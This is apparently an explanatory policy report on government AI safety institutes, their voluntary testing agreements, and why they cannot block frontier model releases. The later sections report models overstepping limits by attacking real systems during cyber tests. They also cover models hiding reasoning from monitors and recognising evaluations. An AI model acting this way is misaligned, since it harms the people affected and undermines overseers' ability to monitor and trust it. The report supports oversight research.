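# Government AI Safety Institutes: Testing Frontier Models Without the Power to Block Them

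## What are AI safety institutes, and in what sense do they control anything?

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. It focuses mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Its testers check, for example, whether a model would help a user break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether a user could get past the safeguards that the developer added to prevent harmful use. They often do this before the developer releases the model to customers or the public, which is called pre-deployment testing. Developers take part voluntarily. An institute can report the results to the developer and to its own government, but it cannot order the developer to hold a model back.

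The UK and US governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023, the month of the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea to the British Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then the AI Safety Institute. Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and Canada started work on its own institute. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network, according to the OECD's *AI Safety Institutes* (2024). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists South Korea, Australia, France, Germany and Italy among the members, although not every member had an institute when the network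 began. Unlike the institutes, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator and can impose sanctions.

| Country | Name in late 2026 | Host | Legal basis | Formal power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government decision, 2023 | None |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | Executive decision, 2023 | None; it works through voluntary agreements |
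| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Government decision, 2024 | None |

### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo, Fort and Guest call the British, American and Japanese bodies the first wave. All three were technical government bodies with researchers at their core. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving and the US institute recruited Paul Christiano, both well known for AI safety research. The institutes' mandate covered the safety of advanced AI, while other departments handled the rest of AI policy, and none of the three had regulatory powers.

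According to Araujo and colleagues, the institutes' lack of strong public powers spared them the heavy procedures that come with such powers, and kept them out of some of the politics of regulating an economically important industry. They also suggest that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refused might face stronger enforcement later. This is a 2024 judgment about companies' motives. If it is right, the companies cooperated partly because of a power that the institutes themselves did not hold.

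Much of that survey is now out of date. In 2024 only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute later ran a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart, according to NIST. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the US, a January 2025 executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts as a loss of outside constraint on the laboratories. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would focus more on the commercial potential of AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety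 Institute* (2025).

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By October the American center was called CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes it as a Commerce Department unit with a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

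The legal position has changed less than the names. The center's own NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help for industry with voluntary standards. Nothing on the list would let the center delay, refuse or withdraw a model. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST. A statutory basis would make a center harder to abolish but would not, on its own, give it the power to refuse a model.

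### The control loop

Whether an AI safety institute controls anything depends on what control means. Safety engineering has a fairly exact answer in STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, then at MIT, developed partly to explain accidents in which no single component had failed. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats safety as a problem of control and says accidents happen when a system does not adequately enforce the constraints that keep its behavior safe.

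One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. When a signal arrived that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere, even though every component had worked as specified.

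This case illustrates the terms used to describe a control loop. The *controller* is whoever or whatever keeps a process within safe limits, in this case the computer. The *controlled process* is the reaction. A *control action* is something the controller does to change the process, such as increasing the flow of water. *Feedback* is the information the controller receives about the state of the process. The *process model* is the controller's picture of the process: its current state, how that state can change, and the relations that must hold for it to remain safe. A thermostat's model may need only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a great many. An error in the process model can make a system fail even when all its other parts work. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, mistook sensor noise for a landing and shut down the descent engines too early.

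Leveson takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby four conditions for controlling a system:

- The controller must have a goal.
- The controller must be able to affect the state of the system.
- The controller must be, or contain, a model of the system.
- The controller must be able to ascertain the state of the system.

Her later book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), calls these the goal, action, model and observability conditions. For an AI safety institute, the controlled process would be a developer's work on a frontier model, including the decision to release it. Institutes exist to observe this process, and they employ technical staff to build the process model.

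The goal condition is less simple than it looks, because neither the UK institute's mission nor CAISI's is to keep dangerous models off the market. According to the 2024 OECD post, the UK institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which it could do by monitoring those advances well, even if every dangerous model went on sale. CAISI is to evaluate models, serve as industry's main point of contact in government, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

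The action condition is the one that institutes do not meet by themselves. Leveson draws a regulated industry as a hierarchy, with the legislature at the top, then agencies, courts and insurers, then company management, and the physical process at the bottom. Each level imposes constraints on the level below, such as regulations or certification requirements, and receives feedback from it. An institute receives feedback from the developer but has no way of its own to impose constraints on the developer.

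*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a different list of requirements for control: the ability to set and re-set goals, a working control loop, "requisite variety", and subsystems that pursue aligned goals. Requisite variety, another of Ashby's ideas, means roughly that a controller needs as many different responses as the process has ways of going wrong. An institute can warn the developer, inform ministers or publish. If the developer goes ahead despite the warning, the institute has no further response of its own, so the same gap would appear under this account.

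Engineers developed these tools for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STAMP to systems that contain AI, but it does not use STAMP to settle whether a developer should deploy a more capable model, and it leaves open whether STAMP would hold for AI that surpasses people. Applying STAMP to institutes is more modest, since it concerns people and organizations, which Leveson's hierarchy already includes. It helps to locate a missing connection but cannot determine how much risk is too much.

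### The same danger in two loops

Suppose a company develops a medicine for high blood pressure that damages the liver in a small share of patients. The company cannot legally sell it without the regulator's approval, so it must apply and hand over its trial data. The regulator's reviewers notice abnormal liver tests in the data, which serve as feedback. They draw on what they know of similar drugs, which forms their process model, to estimate how many people would fall ill if doctors prescribed this one widely. They then refuse approval, a control action that keeps the medicine off the market whether or not the company agrees. The company may lower the dose, run another trial and apply again, which gives the regulator new data and closes the loop. It may also challenge the refusal, but it cannot sell the medicine in the meantime.

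Suppose that a developer gives an institute access to a frontier model a few weeks before the planned launch. The testers find that phrasing requests a certain way defeats the safeguards, and that the model then gives an untrained user real help in making a dangerous pathogen. This is feedback again, and as before, people will probably die if the product is released as it is. The testers estimate how much the model adds to what such a user could do without it. Their process model is arguably shakier than the regulator's, because it depends heavily on who will use the model and with what tools. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue more generally that a model's good performance on tests does not by itself establish that the system around it is safe. Still, the testers have found something definite here, and they report it to the developer.

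The resemblance ends here, because the institute's report informs the developer but does not change the release. The developer may strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch, or decide that the testers have exaggerated the risk and launch on the planned day. A regulator can act on its findings itself, whereas an institute needs the company whose conduct is in question to agree to act.

The developer's consent matters at two other points. The testers saw the model because the developer gave them access, and they will learn whether a repair works only if the developer gives them access again. Leveson's account of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows why retesting matters. Operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. Similarly, a developer's assurance that it has improved its safeguards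 doesn't show that they work, which a new test could check.

Of these dependencies, the one at the action step is the hardest to fix with better tests. A law that only guaranteed full access would leave an institute well informed about a launch it could not delay. An institute with the power to stop releases but little access would also work poorly, because it would be guessing about which releases to stop.

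### Is advice a control action?

The main objection to this account is that it defines control too narrowly. A warning from a government laboratory may influence a developer's executives. Publishing the warning may alarm customers, investors and the press, and a company that ignored it and then had the predicted accident would badly damage its reputation. On this view, advice and publicity are also control actions, though softer than a refusal.

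Leveson's own writing gives the objection a good deal of support. She includes culture and self-interest among the social controls that can keep a system safe. In her view, control need not be rigid, and her model does not imply that safety requires government regulation. She thinks it is much better for company management to take responsibility, because management directly controls design. She also writes that software that only informs a human operator, without issuing commands, is still "indirectly controlling the process", and that an error in it can still cause an accident. An institute's report could be described the same way.

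But a decision aid controls a process only through an operator who has working controls and wants to keep the process within its limits. The computer at the English reactor sounded its alarm as specified, but the flow of water stayed low. A developer has the controls, but it may not want the same limits as the institute when a launch is at stake. Its promises do not settle the matter, because it can rewrite them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories have the weakest institutional design of the governance arrangements it compares. It cites Anthropic, which revised its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without consulting government bodies. Leveson adds that government has to step in where companies are unwilling or unable to carry out their responsibilities for public safety.

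Bodies that cannot give orders still differ in how much cooperation they can require. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses Leveson's methods to study how a Dutch city oversees software that helps caseworkers judge welfare claims. The municipal ombudsman has a supervisory mandate from the city council, and the city must cooperate with its investigations. Civil society groups have no formal authority. They do research and try to influence policymakers or the ombudsman, who have more. An AI safety institute is a public body, like the ombudsman, but where a developer may decline to cooperate, its formal position is closer to that of the civil society groups.

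The objection is right that institutes can exert influence, so the useful question is how much effect that influence has when a developer resists. An institute has *weak enforcement power* if its findings can change a release only when someone else chooses to act on them, and if the developer faces no legal consequence for declining. A *binding* result, by contrast, carries a legal duty and a consequence for breaching it. Both terms describe the institute's own position. A government may have strong powers elsewhere and choose to use them in response to a test.

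By that definition the institutes' enforcement power is weak in law, but it might still be strong in practice. It would be strong if developers regularly delayed or withheld valuable models because of an institute's findings, with no minister, court or major customer forcing the decision. Advice and reputation would then have most of the effect of a legal order. Quick repairs of flaws that an institute has pointed out are little evidence of such power, since most developers would want to make them anyway and they may cost almost nothing. If the changes developers made were mostly inexpensive, or if they made expensive ones only after an authority with legal powers had stepped in, the institutes' power would be weak in practice too.

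## What do the voluntary access agreements promise?

Developers give institutes access to their models under agreements that contain few firm commitments, at least in the public parts. Six terms matter most: when the institute receives a model, how deep its access goes, what each side must keep confidential, who may publish the results, how either side can leave, and whether the institute has any say over the release. The British government has published the full text of its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the public knows the American agreements mainly from press releases. On the public record, no agreement in either country gives an institute a say over a release.

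### Bletchley, November 2023

On November 2, 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, leaders from ten countries and the European Union discussed safety testing with executives from ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) presents the outcome as a chair's statement, the host's account of what the participants recognized rather than a contract between them. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister said the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. The minister also welcomed commitments companies made at the summit to work with the new British institute so it could test frontier models before deployment.

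A UK government (2023) press release presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. Governments accepted a role in making sure external testing happens, and hoped to pass results to other countries "where relevant".

These commitments attach no consequence to a bad result. They also do not specify a number of days or a depth of access, so it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their commitments by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but Haven could not establish whether it had given the British institute access to any before launch.

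### The US memoranda of August 2024

On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. Such a memorandum states shared intentions and usually creates no enforceable duties. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda established a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on potential safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

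NIST announced the memoranda but did not publish them, so outsiders do not know how early access begins, what makes a model "major", who decides that, or whether the testers may ask for a version without safeguards. Haven pointed out that the announcement named no enforcement mechanism and no consequence for disregarding the results, and did not define an actionable finding. The missing definition may matter as much as the missing penalty, because unless the two sides have agreed in advance on what result should delay a launch, a developer can treat a finding as minor and never have to reject it openly.

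The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer.

### The UK memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses UK AISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three state that they are voluntary and not legally binding. They deal mostly with economic growth and public services, and only briefly with security.

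The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits both sides to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but does not mention testing before release. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser still. OpenAI and the government will work to understand and reduce security risks, and this work "may include" a new program for sharing technical information with UK AISI.

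Google DeepMind promised the most. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it provides UK AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. The memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean access before other outside researchers or before customers. Google DeepMind could therefore plausibly argue that giving UK AISI a model on launch day met the commitment. The parties also agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in competitions for government contracts. This is a sensible safeguard against favoritism, but with it the department gave up one of the few ways it might have rewarded cooperation or penalized a refusal.

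On the same day, UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate research memorandum. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it covers shared data and ideas, joint publications, and studies of topics such as monitoring the written reasoning models produce before answering. The joint publications would come from this research, and the announcement does not mention any right for UK AISI to publish test results on a particular model.

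These memoranda may not be the whole arrangement. Each allows separate binding agreements, and the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI mention existing partnerships with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Working terms on testing and secrecy could be in documents that the memoranda neither quote nor list. Companies have also given more than the memoranda require. AISI has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with in-depth access that included non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but the published texts don't oblige either company to do the same for its next model.

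Microsoft joined in May 2026, with agreements in both the US and the UK. The UK AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and on how well safeguards hold up. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft wrote that it would apply what it learned directly to how it designs, tests and deploys its systems. This is the closest any company statement about these agreements comes to a promise to act on findings, but it appears in a company blog post, and Microsoft would decide for itself what it had learned.

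Some agreements do not go as far as testing. Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. The institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) ("We have signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic of the US") describes the memorandum, which provides for an exchange of information and good practice on how companies evaluate models.

### The US agreements of May 2026

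On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow the government to evaluate models before they are publicly available and to assess them again afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the 2024 announcement did:

- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what the model itself is able to do.
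- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.
- CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

The first item describes what developers often do, and NIST does not call it a requirement. The release also lists "voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' purposes, so the developer decides how to respond to a finding.

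CAISI had meanwhile renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The 2024 press release may therefore no longer describe the two companies' terms with the center, and NIST has not explained what changed. On the drafting, it has said only that the agreements needed flexibility to keep up with advances in AI. The need for flexibility is a fair reason not to fix a list of tests in advance, but it does not explain why the notice period or the exit terms should be secret.

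In the table below, "no term" means that the published text does not address the point. "Unpublished" means that the agreement may contain a term that outsiders cannot read.

| Term | Bletchley undertakings, 2023 | US memoranda, 2024 | UK memoranda, 2025 | US agreements, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and after deployment; no dates | Before and after public release; notice period unpublished | No term; "priority" access from Google DeepMind | Before and after public release; notice period unpublished |
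| Depth | No term | Unpublished | No term | Safeguards often reduced or removed; required depth unpublished |
| Confidentiality | No term | Unpublished | Google DeepMind: data privacy law applies; others: no term | Classified testing possible; other terms unpublished |
| Publication of results | Ambition to share with other countries | Unpublished | No term | Unpublished |
| Exit | No term | Unpublished | Google DeepMind: 36-month term; others: no term | Unpublished |
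| Say over release | None | None announced | None | None announced |

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a testing arrangement for frontier models: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, who would act through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing models before release for nearly two years.

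Under section 3(a), the officials develop a classified benchmarking process for assessing AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination in consultation with several other officials, none of them from Commerce or NIST. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not be able to tell in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on them. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

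Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early partly so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

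The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners. Press accounts, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), often describe them as the 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1 and to the public on November 1. Government access could begin on August 2, which is 30 days before the partners receive the model and 91 days before the public does. If the developer instead planned the public launch for September 2, government access could begin only 31 days before it. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases.

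Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered access for two days would comply with the text. The order counts from the model's release to partners, which would never happen if a developer used the model only inside the company.

This arrangement suits a government that wants to give defenders a head start. If testers find that a model can break into a common kind of server, the trusted partners can repair their own servers before attackers get the same model. The arrangement is much less useful to a government that wants to decide whether the model should be released, because the order attaches no consequence to the test results. The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the voluntary structure could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

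Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority that other laws already give federal departments. The government could therefore still restrict a model under another statute, as the Commerce Department did with export controls ten days after the order. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

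### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3, 2026 that it had completed the framework by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through it with a larger group that, according to Forlini, included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Three people told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish the document and would give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

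If the framework follows the order, it contains rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure that apply while the government has a model. These terms are missing from the public record of the earlier agreements. The framework should also set out how trusted partners get early access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could cut off UK AISI's access to unreleased American models, and British officials may never have seen it.

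There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because published test questions could end up in a model's training data and detailed results could show attackers which models to use. But these reasons apply only weakly to the rules on timing and confidentiality. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, though a White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" the document to everyone.

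The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued federal agencies over the framework's missing details, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had still not released the framework, which it finalized in August. The government then handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the substance redacted. By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

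### What a developer may lawfully do

Commentators with different politics doubt that the American arrangement is voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime within weeks of the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion in August, citing OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI may well have judged that refusing was too risky because of what other parts of the government might do, but neither the order nor any published agreement required it to comply.

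The table below covers only the agreements and the order, not other laws. "Yes" means that no published term prevents the step. As for the row on versions, a developer has no published duty to submit the version it will eventually sell, and it may keep training a model after the testers have finished. But it may not lie about what it has submitted, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime.

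| Step | UK memoranda | US agreements with CAISI | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to give access | Yes; not legally binding | Yes; participation is voluntary, but exit terms are unpublished | Yes; the framework is voluntary |
| Submit late | Yes; no deadline | Yes; any deadline is unpublished | Yes; 30 days is a maximum |
| Submit a different version | Yes; no version specified | Yes; any rule on versions is unpublished | Yes; the order has no rule on versions, and the framework is unpublished |
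| Ignore the findings | Yes | Yes; product improvements are voluntary | Yes; no duty follows from a finding |
| Release anyway | Yes | Yes; no announced term gives CAISI a say | Yes under section 3, but the government keeps its powers under other laws |

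## What can an institute see of a frontier model, and what stays hidden?

The published agreements hardly mention depth of access, so the developer decides what an institute sees of each model. In 2026 UK AISI had enough access to measure what some models could do with their safeguards off, and to read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Institutes see much less of the months before submission, when the developer may already be using the same model, or a stronger one, inside the company. Leveson's observability condition therefore holds fairly well for the test but hardly at all for the rest of the process.

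### Six levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and examine the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, and white-box access adds full access to them. But black-box access covers very different situations, and none of the three levels includes the developer's records, so a finer division describes an institute's access better.

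At the shallowest level of access, testers use the model as a customer would. They can find out whether the product refuses dangerous requests and whether a determined user can get around the refusals, but they learn little about the model behind the safeguards. A model that won't help attack a computer network may lack the skill, or its safeguards may be hiding that skill. According to the same paper, limits on the number of requests can also leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics.

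Switching the safeguards off removes much of this doubt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that UK AISI has had this kind of access. The institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Testers using a product that refuses hacking tasks would probably not have seen this behavior.

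Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. Reading it helps testers tell a refusal or a weak attempt from a real inability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) argued that it also offers a rare chance to spot an intent to misbehave, and warned that the chance might not last. UK AISI used Mythos 5's reasoning to investigate the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning was useful to the investigators as something to check, but would have been misleading if taken at face value.

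This kind of evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AISI technical report, concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are eroding, some faster than the institute expected. For example, models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so the reasoning they do write need not contain as much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best model managed problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic'. Can it dodge monitoring too?"), a Chinese news account of the findings.

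OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models (models before their later training) can do more without written reasoning. They also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can improve its control over what it writes. They call both measures imperfect proxies. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehavior is hard to conceal or takes a long chain of reasoning.

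Fine-tuning is a deeper form of access, in which testers train the model further on their own examples. If a dangerous ability returns after a little training, the developer's safety training had suppressed it without removing it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Testers with access to a model's internals can read the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These may show that the model is treating a situation as a test even when its output doesn't mention this. No published agreement promises an institute either kind of access. Developers inspect internals themselves, and Anthropic has done so to look for evaluation awareness.

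Training data and company records are the hardest things for an institute to see. They can show what happened when no outside tester was present, if someone looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which the company disclosed in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had held the evidence of the fourth incident for months without noticing it, and an institute with access only to the model could not have found it.

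| Access | What testers can learn | What it leaves hidden | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a customer | Whether the product refuses dangerous requests | What the model could do without safeguards | Open to anyone once the product is on sale |
| Safeguards off | What the model itself can do | Whether the product's safeguards work | UK AISI had it for Mythos 5; as of May, developers often gave it to CAISI |
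| Reasoning text | The model's written reasons for its actions | Anything it works out without writing | UK AISI had it for Mythos 5 |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that safety training has suppressed | How the developer uses the model | No published agreement promises it |
| Internals | Signs of things the model does not write | How the developer uses the model | No published agreement promises it |
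| Training data and records | Behavior in training and internal use | Anything the developer did not record | METR saw part of OpenAI's records after an incident |

### Short windows and missing proof

No published agreement guarantees an institute a minimum time with a model, and the American framework caps early access at 30 days. Time matters because a model may fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. UK AISI tests hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks the model tries to break into. In May 2026 a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If its true success rate was 30%, testers with time for only three attempts would have seen no success about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and might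 have reported that the model could not complete the range.

Rare behavior is even harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, testers have about a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. A popular product may handle that many in minutes, so its customers could easily encounter a problem that careful testers had missed.

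A longer testing window would help, but failing to find a capability would still not prove that the model lacks it. Completing a range shows that a model can do it, while ten failures in a row show only that it failed with the testers' instructions, software and budget. Even with the same setup, ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. A customer or an attacker may also have better tools. An institute's finding of danger is therefore more reliable than its finding of safety, and a developer that treats failed attempts as proof that a model cannot do something is claiming more than the test supports.

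UK AISI also lost testing time because of its own incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most testing only around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. During the pause, a developer could have launched a model that had not gone through those tests. The tighter controls may also make the tests less realistic, since the institute had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it.

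### The version that reaches users

The May result also shows how quickly a test can go out of date. UK AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview about a month before. The newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the model, outperformed it and was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. Both versions had the same name. A minister who had read only the first results would have underestimated the model Anthropic then had.

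UK AISI could correct the picture in this case because it had access to both versions. It can't count on having such access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the institute had no pre-release access to a later model in the same line.

Testing a model without its safeguards may overstate the immediate danger, because the model can then do things that an ordinary customer of the finished product cannot make it do. The results are still the right ones for judging what happens if someone defeats the safeguards or steals the model. To judge the product itself, testers need the finished version with its safeguards on. That version may not exist until shortly before launch, so an institute that wants to make both judgments needs access at least twice.

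### Evaluation awareness

The fourth limit is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This limit would remain even if an institute had ample time and the right version of the model. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behavior during testing is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

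The 96% is the share of test runs in which the question came up. It doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or how often it changed its behavior as a result. There is also no comparable figure for ordinary use. If the question comes up just as often in Mythos 5.2's work for paying customers, the model cannot tell tests from real work. If it rarely comes up outside tests, the model can recognize them, which would be much more worrying. An institute would need records of real use to find out which is true.

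Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing an effect on behavior. The company uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate the direction or size of the effect on the model's choices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an earlier figure of about 29% of transcripts for Mythos Preview. That figure counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, so it is not comparable to the 43%.

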